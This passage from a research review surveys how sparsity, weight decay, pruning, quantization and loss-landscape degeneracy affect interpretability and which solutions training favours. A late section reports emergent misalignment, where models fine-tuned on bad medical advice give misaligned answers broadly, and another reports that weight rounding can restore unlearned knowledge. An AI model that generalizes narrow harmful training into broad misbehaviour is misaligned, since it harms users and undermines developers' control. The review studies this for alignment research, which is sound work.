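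Removing LayerNorm made direct logit attribution exact. This method divides an output score among the parts of the network that added to the final signal, and without the last normalization, the score is the sum of their contributions. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of changing one internal signal, did not become significantly more accurate, possibly because attention and feed-forward layers are still nonlinear. Removing LayerNorm also does not separate overlapping features.

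### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examine when a single weight matters, instead of studying circuits, in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set the weight to zero and collect the places in a text where the network's predictions change most. A language model then writes up to 100 short Python functions meant to describe those places.

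To test a function, they remove the weight everywhere, then restore it only in the parts of the text that the function selects. This should undo at least 75% of the increase in loss caused by the removal, while restoring the weight only in the rest of the text should undo at most 25%. The function may select no more than half of the text, and the weight counts as robustly explained only if the function also works on ten new samples of text.

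| Model | Explained on the original text | Robustly explained on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models have the same architecture and training text, so they give the cleanest comparison. The percentages cover only nonzero weights. Out of every 100 weights, the dense model has 1.5 explained and 98.5 unexplained. About 98% of the sparse model's weights are zero, so out of every 100 it has roughly 0.2 explained and 1.8 unexplained. Most of the reduction in unexplained weights comes from having fewer nonzero weights.

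Some explanations are very specific. One weight in the code model matters at the words "import" and "from". A neuron responds to numbers, and which of its nine incoming weights matter depends partly on how many digits the number has.

The method describes when a weight matters but doesn't explain what it computes. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, though the four models ranked in the same order. Dense models have fewer weights with a large individual effect, so noise affects their scores more. The difference between sparse and dense models is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

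### Sparsity imposed after training

Pruning a network after training does not seem to have the same benefit. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned 70% or 90% of the weights of a vision transformer and retrained it to recover accuracy. A dense copy received the same retraining, to separate the effect of pruning from that of retraining.

Pruning made the weights more modular, meaning they divided more cleanly into groups with few connections between them. The modularity score doubled from 0.27 to 0.54 at 70% sparsity and reached 1.03 at 90%. But pruning did not shrink the circuits. Zhang extracted circuits for 100 ImageNet classes, controlled for normalization, and trimmed the circuits until each matched its own model equally well. An average class needed 15.0% of the dense network's nodes, or about 11,000. After Wanda pruning, it needed 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more.

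The pruned circuits contained between a ninth and a third as many weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network. In a comparison that included the dense copy, retraining alone added 0.24 points to circuit size, and pruning added another 0.58. When removed nodes were replaced in a different way, the increase disappeared in one of the 90% sparse models. The safest conclusion is that pruning did not make the circuits smaller.

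Zhang's result suggests that a network's computation becomes simpler only if the network learns under a sparsity limit. This doesn't contradict the findings on language models, because image classification is a different task and even 90% sparsity leaves 100 times as many weights as the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues.

Sparse factorization may be another way to get small circuits from a dense network. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones. Each unit between the two matrices connects a few inputs to a few outputs. When they replaced one matrix at a time, the resulting circuits needed fewer edges than those from two trained alternatives. Exact factorizations with dense factors needed more edges, so the benefit came from sparsity and not just from splitting the matrix.

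Replacing all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 Small was harder, because small errors accumulated. Retraining the nonzero values lowered the loss from 3.90 to 3.44. A model trained sparsely from the start reached 3.45 with the same number of nonzero weights but used about 140 times as much text. On two of four tasks, removing this second model's supposed circuits had almost no effect or helped. This is weak evidence about the models of Gao and colleagues, because the second model was only about 68% sparse.

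Yan and colleagues show that networks are hard to read partly because of how their weights are written down. They rewrote single matrices in a different form while keeping the network's behaviour nearly the same. However, they retrained the full replacement, so it is a new network that only behaves like GPT-2.

### Weight decay can reduce superposition by dropping features

In a toy model, weight decay controls how many features the network represents. Liu and colleagues trained a model that compresses 1,000 features, some common and some rare, into 10 to 100 dimensions and then reconstructs them. With large decay, the model represented about as many features as it had dimensions, which they call weak superposition. With small decay, it represented nearly all the features as overlapping vectors, which they call strong superposition. For their main experiments on strong superposition, they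 made decay negative, which pulled each feature's vector towards length 1.

The L1 effect of weight decay on products explains why. The model uses each feature's arrow twice, once to compress the feature and once to reconstruct it, so the strength s of the reconstruction is the square of the arrow's length. For a feature that appears with probability p and overlaps with no others, an L2 penalty of strength γ gives the objective

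(4/3)p(1 − s)² + γs,

where 4/3 is the average squared size of a feature when it appears. The best s is 1 − 3γ/(8p), or zero if p is below 3γ/8. With γ = 0.01, a feature that appears in 10% of examples keeps 96% of its strength, while one that appears in 0.3% disappears. The experiments used a modified AdamW, so the exact threshold would differ.

With less superposition, this model therefore represents fewer features. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank and the model represents only the 50 most common of 1,000 features, the other 950 account for 40% of all occurrences. At equal width, models with stronger superposition had lower loss, so comparing them with the easier-to-interpret models does not hold loss constant.

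Liu and colleagues measured the overlap between the output layer's vectors for different tokens in four language model families, with up to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/m, as the theory of strong superposition predicts. They did not vary weight decay in a language model, but developers usually train language models with positive decay, so decay of ordinary strength evidently doesn't prevent superposition. One possible reason is that the cross-entropy loss can be lower when a rare token's vector points away from the others.

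A test in language models would need to compare models with different decay but equal loss, and count the rare features each one keeps. Liu and colleagues recommend encouraging superposition because it could help small models match larger ones. If they are right, training for performance conflicts with training for readable neurons.

### Features after rounding

With low precision, the practical question is whether an explanation of the original network still holds after rounding. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, applied sparse autoencoders trained on two full-precision models to rounded versions of those models. A feature counted as surviving if its activations on the same text before and after rounding had a correlation above 0.9.

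| Bits | Pythia-70M: features surviving | Pythia-70M: change in perplexity | Gemma-2-2B: features surviving | Gemma-2-2B: change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | +1.0% | 99.1% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86.3% | +2.3% | 81.3% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62.4% | +14.7% | 51.3% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38.0% | +71.2% | 27.7% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 14.5% | +371.1% | 12.4% | +46.1% |

At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved even though almost a fifth of its features fell below the threshold. Its perplexity is an erratic measurement, since it rose, fell and rose again as the number of bits decreased. Feature survival declined steadily in both models, and nearly half of Gemma's features fell below the threshold at 6 bits, where perplexity had hardly changed.

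Most of the features that failed at 6 bits had become less accurate but had not disappeared. In Gemma, none had a correlation below 0.5. Features with weak signals failed most often. Only 5% of those in the quarter with the lowest peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. Duan used simple rounding, so methods that compensate for rounding errors might preserve more features. Because the autoencoder stayed fixed, a low correlation could mean either that the network lost a feature or that it now represents the feature in a slightly different direction.

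Pruning harmed much the same features when Duan adjusted it to have a similar effect on perplexity. This seems to conflict with a result from Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025). In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, they found that autoencoders trained on the original GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B still worked on versions with half the weights pruned, and did only slightly worse than autoencoders trained on those pruned versions. Gupte and colleagues mostly measured how well the whole dictionary described the signals, whereas Duan checked each feature separately. A dictionary can describe a network's signals well overall even if some of its features respond to different tokens than before.

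An explanation found at full precision therefore needs to be checked again on the model people use. Most features survive at 8 bits, but few survive at 4 bits. Neither study examines whether a compressed model is easier to interpret than the original.

### Does degeneracy make a network easier to read?

*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq et al.) gives a general argument that ignoring degenerate weights should make networks easier to interpret. These weights can change without affecting the output, so they hide the structure that produces it. A description that leaves them out should have fewer parts and fewer interactions.

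For example, suppose two neurons always have activations a and 2a, and a neuron in the next layer gives them weights 3 and 1. Their weighted sum is always 3a + 2a = 5a. Changing the weights to 5 and 0 gives the same sum and removes a connection. If the next layer has 1,000 neurons, a similar change to each one's weights can remove 1,000 connections in total.

Bushnaq and colleagues also consider rectified linear units that switch on for exactly the same examples, which can be recombined in a similar way. For fully connected networks, they prove that some description has at least one missing interaction for every flat direction these two patterns create, not counting the directions that come from rescaling, which every such unit allows.

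They point out that weight decay removes the part of the weights that acts on directions the activations don't use. This does not necessarily remove connections. In the example, decay favours (1, 2) because it has the smallest sum of squares among the weights that give 5a. Both connections remain, and one becomes zero only if we rotate the axes to match the activations.

Their second argument concerns modules, parts of a network that work separately. With the loss w₁²w₂², either weight can move away from zero without raising the loss, but not both, so the two flat directions interfere with each other. Flat directions in modules that share no signals can't interfere like this. Other things being equal, a modular network should therefore have a lower local learning coefficient (LLC), and training that favours a low LLC should favour modules. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that other things may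 not be equal, because weights between modules can add flat directions of their own and non-modular solutions may be far more common.

A companion paper, *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), tested the first argument. Its method drops directions that do not affect the output and chooses new axes that reduce interactions between neighbouring layers. The method isolated the relevant features in small networks trained on modular addition and CIFAR-10. In two small language models, the interactions remained fairly dense and the features were no more interpretable than those from principal component analysis, a standard way to choose axes.

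Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, is a likely reason for the failure. A new set of axes has at most one axis per dimension, so it cannot give every feature its own.

The LLC also doesn't measure much of what makes a network readable. Rotating a layer's signals and weights together can mix two features that each had their own neuron, without changing the function or the LLC. In the toy model of Chen and colleagues, the pentagon has a lower LLC than the hexagon because it leaves out one feature, but its two neurons still mix the other five. In the example with w⁸, the random lookup table has a lower LLC than the simple function. A network with a low LLC may therefore have a readable mechanism, but it may also lack a feature or contain a memorized table.

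The modular addition results fit the argument better, since the estimated LLC fell as the networks came to rely on a readable algorithm. But those estimates compare the same network at different points in training. A direct test would compare separately trained networks of equal loss to see whether those with lower LLCs have smaller circuits that also pass faithfulness tests.

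## Whether simpler solutions are the intended ones

A readable network can still do something its developers did not want. Using weight decay, normalization, low precision or pruning to influence which solutions training finds makes sense only if the solutions they favour also behave as intended on inputs unlike the training data. Levine points out that researchers can currently observe how a network trained by gradient descent extrapolates, but cannot predict it.

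### The case for using them on purpose

Intended behaviour is often one rule that applies everywhere. An unintended solution that fits the same data may need that rule plus an addition, such as a table of memorized answers or a condition that switches to other behaviour outside training. The addition depends on extra weights that the data must constrain, so it should raise the local learning coefficient (LLC). By the free energy formula, the plain rule then has about n^Δλ times the Bayesian posterior probability of the other solution at equal loss, where n is the number of examples and Δλ is the difference in LLC. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 5, the factor is 10²⁰.

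If simpler solutions are the intended ones, any pressure towards compact or degenerate solutions would favour the intended behaviour, even if developers did not know what the alternatives were. Extra training examples, by contrast, mostly rule out failures that someone has already thought of. Small networks that switch from memorizing modular addition examples to applying a general rule fit this hypothesis well.

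The argument fails if measures of simplicity do not predict behaviour on new inputs, or if the unintended behaviour is the simpler one.

### How well sharpness predicts generalization

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, ran the first large comparison of generalization measures. They trained 2,187 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of seven settings with three values each, and stopped each at a training loss of about 0.01. They checked how well each measure ranked the networks by the gap between training and test error. They scored the rankings with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if a measure puts every pair of networks in the right order and 0 if it does no better than guessing.

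| Measure | All networks | Networks that differ only in weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.741 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.338 |
| Norm of the weights | 0.073 | 0.124 |
| Bound based on the largest singular values | −0.537 | −0.073 |
| Strength of weight decay | – | 0.735 |

The path norm combines the products of weights along every route from input to output. Sharpness did best, ordering about 74% of all pairs correctly, compared with about 54% for the norm of the weights. The right-hand column is more informative about weight decay. More decay usually meant a smaller gap, but the norm of the final weights was a poor predictor of which network had the smaller gap. Sharpness predicted this about as well as the decay setting did, so sharpness may cause the improvement or may just reflect how much decay a network received.

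Averages like these can hide failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures and found at least one set of conditions for each in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change.

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, extended the test to larger models and unfamiliar inputs. They used adaptive sharpness, which is measured by changing each weight in proportion to its size, so the rescaling trick of Dinh and colleagues doesn't affect it. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, sharpness had almost no correlation with error or a negative one. Among 50 BERT language models that differed only in their random seeds, error on one set of unfamiliar sentences ranged from 45% to 95%, but its correlation with sharpness never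 exceeded 0.04.

In a third group, 72 versions of the image model CLIP, flatter solutions did consistently worse on unfamiliar kinds of images such as sketches. High learning rates in fine-tuning gave flatter solutions but damaged the pretrained features that made the model robust. Among the ImageNet transformers that were otherwise regularized similarly, those trained with more weight decay fairly consistently made fewer errors on unfamiliar images. Their sharpness did not reflect this improvement, so weight decay can help in ways that sharpness does not explain.

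Andriushchenko and colleagues also show that the right measure of sharpness depends on the task. One example is a linear model where each coefficient is the product of two weights. With suitable scaling, sharpness averaged over random changes to the weights equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and sharpness in the worst direction equals the largest absolute value. The coefficients (1, 0) score 1 on both measures, while (0.6, 0.6) score 1.2 on the first and 0.6 on the second. Average sharpness is lower for (1, 0), which suits a task where most inputs are irrelevant, and worst-case sharpness is lower for (0.6, 0.6), which suits a task where all inputs matter.

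### What later studies add

Later work has mostly strengthened these doubts. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found that networks trained with weight decay or data augmentation often reached sharper minima, and that these could generalize better and be better calibrated. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* likewise found no flat minimum that performed as well as its sharp ones. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, showed that the path norm is unstable. For a ResNet-50, it began near 100,000 with stochastic gradient descent but was near 0.1 with Adam at the same learning rate, and test error hardly differed.

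Some researchers still expect that a better definition of sharpness will predict generalization. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes one and reports that it correlates strongly with generalization. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) proposes another, which remained predictive when training departed from the expected procedure.

Results are more encouraging in experiments that directly lower sharpness during training. In *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024), the original form of sharpness-aware minimization beat Adam by 4.76% on unfamiliar kinds of data, and the strongest variants beat it by 8.01%. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, found that using the method for only the last one to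 five epochs gave an image classifier nearly the same test error as using it throughout, and a solution about as flat. But the method changes more than sharpness, and earlier work found that low sharpness alone does not explain all of its benefit. It can therefore be useful for training even if sharpness is a poor way to choose between finished networks.

The LLC has a shorter record as a predictor. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) notes that its link to generalization has so far been shown only in experiments, without a theoretical guarantee. Such a guarantee would normally cover new examples of the same kind as the training data, but it would not establish which of two rules a network follows when both fit the training data equally well.

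### When the wrong cue is simpler

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in training but not elsewhere. Levine describes a simplified game in which the coin is almost always at the right end of the level. When the coin is always there, "move right" and "go to the coin" fit the training data equally well. "Move right" is simpler because it does not require finding the coin, but it is not the intended rule.

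Experiments with images show the same problem. *Neural Redshift* (2024) paired handwritten digits with a band of colour, so that a network could predict the target value from either. Networks with a strong bias towards simple functions relied on the colour. When the researchers increased the scale of the weights, reliance on the digit rose and then fell, so a weaker bias helped only up to a point. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used pictures made of two tiles, both of which predicted the label. Ordinary networks relied on the simpler tile, but changing the activation function could shift their reliance towards either one. The preference therefore depends partly on how the network maps weights to outputs, and is not a fixed property of gradient descent.

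More data can help a network learn the real cue if the shortcut sometimes fails in training. Suppose the shortcut has an LLC 40 lower than the real cue but an average loss 0.01 higher. The free energy formula favours the shortcut up to about 42,600 examples and the real cue after that. If the shortcut never fails in training, more examples of the same kind only favour it further. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict such switches from a related theory of compression and observe them in neural networks. They also identify the reverse case, in which the simpler solution is the intended one and limiting the data keeps a network from learning a complex, unreliable cue.

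### Two cues and an L2 penalty

Suppose the correct answer y is always 1 or −1, and a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The real cue is x₁ = y. In training, a shortcut x₂ = 3y carries the same information on a larger scale. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 fits the training data perfectly. On new inputs the shortcut reverses, so x₂ = −3y.

| Solution | w₁ | w₂ | Sum of squares | Output on new inputs |
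|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real cue only | 1 | 0 | 1 | y |
| Shortcut only | 0 | 0.33 | 0.11 | −y |
| Smallest sum of squares | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.10 | −0.8y |

A tiny L2 penalty selects the last solution, which gets 90% of its output from the shortcut and is wrong on every new input. Without a penalty, weights that start at (1, 0) stay there because the loss is already zero. With the penalty, they drift to about (0.1, 0.3), and the model goes from correct to wrong on new inputs while its training outputs barely change.

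If each coefficient is a product of two weights, the penalty acts on the coefficients' absolute values instead of their squares. This removes the real cue completely, because using the shortcut alone incurs a third of the penalty of using the real cue alone. Pruning the smaller weight of (0.1, 0.3) and retraining also leaves only the shortcut. In the single-weight version, the LLC of the original loss is 1/2 at every solution, so it does not distinguish solutions that use the real cue from those that rely only on the shortcut.

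The result depends on the cues' scale, not on which cue was intended. If the intended cue had the larger scale, the same penalty would favour it and the model would answer correctly. Rescaling both inputs to the same size would give weights of (0.5, 0.5), and their contributions would cancel on new inputs.

Removing the penalty alone does not fix this. Gradient descent that starts from zero weights also reaches (0.1, 0.3), because the gradient always points along (1, 3). *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) finds a similar bias in ordinary training with cross-entropy, which favours solutions that separate the classes by a wide margin relative to the size of the weights. The trained models relied on a shortcut even when a reliable cue predicted every label perfectly. Losses that encourage equal margins on all examples reduced this reliance.

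### Weight decay can favour either rule

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing weight decay on a choice of this kind. The researchers trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of parentheses. A network could succeed by checking either that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses match or that the parentheses nest properly. The training data left out strings such as ")(", where the counts match but the nesting is wrong, so both rules gave the same answers during training. The researchers then tested each network on these strings to see which rule it followed.

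All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. Decay led to more consistent rules, but which rule it favoured depended on depth. Networks with one or three layers became more likely to count, and those with two layers became more likely to check the nesting. Without decay, 18 of the 30 one-layer networks used a cruder rule, judging the unfamiliar strings by their first symbol alone, while with decay every one-layer network counted. The networks had similar accuracy rather than equal loss, and the study did not compare their LLCs.

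*Patterning* supplies part of what is missing, using three-layer networks on the same task. It added training strings intended to change the LLC of one solution relative to the other. Some were properly nested except for extra closing parentheses at the end. Both rules reject these strings, but adding them raised the estimated LLC of networks that check nesting and hardly changed it for networks that count. All 100 networks trained on the new data learned to count. Their average accuracy on the unfamiliar strings, scored by the nesting rule, was 0.4%, compared with 31% for networks trained on the original data.

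A second set of strings raised that average to 49.7%. The researchers had designed these strings to raise the LLC of counting, but they lowered the LLC of both solutions, and that of nesting more. In both experiments, behaviour shifted towards the solution whose LLC had fallen relative to the other's. This is good evidence that the LLC affects which solution training finds, although the new strings may also have steered training in other ways. It is not evidence that a low LLC identifies the intended rule, because the preference for a low LLC eliminated proper nesting in one experiment and encouraged it in the other.

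### Narrow and general misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmful answers about one subject can make it misbehave on others, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not confine the misalignment to medical questions, even when only a sixth of the data was bad.

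Training a model to give bad advice only about medicine required a penalty for changing its output probabilities on other subjects. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

They then compared the narrow and general solutions for three kinds of small trainable addition to a frozen model: a single vector, rank-1 matrices and rank-32 matrices. When they scaled each addition up and down, the general solution reached a lower training loss, usually with a smaller norm. Adding random noise to the additions also raised the general solution's loss more slowly than the narrow solution's. When they removed the extra penalty and continued training, the narrow solution turned back into the general one.

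A possible explanation, from a reader of the post, is that a narrow model has to decide whether each question is medical. If it is only 95% sure, it gives the bad answer at most about 95% of the probability that an unconditional model would, which raises the loss. The case for deliberate use assumed that such conditions carry a penalty. They do seem to here, but the penalty disfavors the less harmful solution.

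Weight decay on such an addition should favour the general solution, since that solution reaches a lower loss with a smaller norm. But the comparison did not vary weight decay, and the lower loss alone would also push training toward the general solution, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of penalizing the norm. Decay also acts differently here than in pretraining, because shrinking the addition to zero restores the original chat model, whereas shrinking all of a network's weights to zero would destroy what it had learned.

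The detailed comparison used one 48-layer model with additions in a single layer, though additions in every layer gave similar results. The wider pattern also appears with other training data. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of prompts on other subjects.

The general solution still has limits. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve combinations of model and training data on 822 prompts. The further a prompt was from the training data, measured in the original model's internal signals, the less harmful the answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content cut the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%.

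Training does not always reach the efficient general solution first. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), stopping early usually prevented broad misalignment while keeping over 90% of performance on the fine-tuning task. With medical data, however, misalignment appeared early and could not be separated from learning the task.

### Small changes that rounding can undo

Low precision raises a different problem, because a model's intended behaviour may depend on very small changes to its weights. Unlearning, for example, uses further training to suppress particular knowledge in a trained model. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that rounding the weights could restore this knowledge. In one case, a model retained 13% of the knowledge after unlearning but about 89% after rounding.

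*QUAIL* (2026) attributes this to the spacing of the rounding grid. If the spacing is 0.02 and unlearning moves a weight from 0.047 to 0.043, both values round to 0.04. At this spacing, if weights are spread evenly within their grid cells, shifting each by 0.002 changes the rounded value of only 10% of them. After rounding, the models from before and after unlearning therefore share most of their weights.

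This explanation is incomplete, because each weight that crosses a rounding boundary moves by a full 0.02. Rounding therefore preserves the average change but concentrates it in large steps on a few weights. Rounding also does not always bring back the unlearned knowledge. With the unlearning method in *KUDA* (2026), the knowledge remained largely suppressed after both 8-bit and 4-bit rounding, although 4-bit rounding somewhat reduced the model's general usefulness.

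These results show that rounding may erase small weight changes, even when those are the changes people care about. Safety fine-tuning could be lost in the same way if it changes the weights as little, but these studies do not test that. Developers would have to check how the rounded model itself behaves.

### An experiment that would test deliberate use

The parentheses task offers a good starting point, because it has two known rules and strings that tell them apart. A test of weight decay could proceed as follows:

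1. Declare one rule to be the intended one.
2. Prepare networks that follow each rule, and estimate their LLCs on data that both rules fit. Use the result to predict which rule training should favour.
3. Train new networks at several strengths of decay, keeping the architecture and data fixed, and stop them all at the same training loss, not counting the penalty.
4. Estimate each network's LLC and find out which rule it follows on the missing strings.
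5. Repeat with many random seeds, then again on a task where the intended rule has the higher LLC.

The number of seeds matters because networks tend to follow one rule or the other. If weight decay raised the share that learn the intended rule from 30% to 50%, researchers would need about 93 networks per setting for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues had 15 for each combination of settings.

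Another group of networks should train without decay, on a learning rate schedule that gives them the same step size relative to their weights as the networks with decay. This control, which D'Angelo and colleagues used for language models, would separate the effect of smaller weights from that of larger relative steps. To test pruning, researchers could branch several runs from one checkpoint and give each the same amount of further training.

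*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) offers a measure that is useful alongside the LLC. The measure estimates the volume of nearby weights that give similar outputs. It needs few samples and works even when the network is not at a minimum of the loss because of weight decay or rounding.

If decay encourages the intended rule only when that rule has the lower LLC, developers could deliberately use decay to encourage the intended behaviour only where they know that behaviour is the simpler one. In that case, the LLC should also differ between networks that learn different rules under the same decay. If it differs only between decay settings, decay may be changing the LLC and the behaviour independently, a possibility that Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues raise for every measure of this kind.
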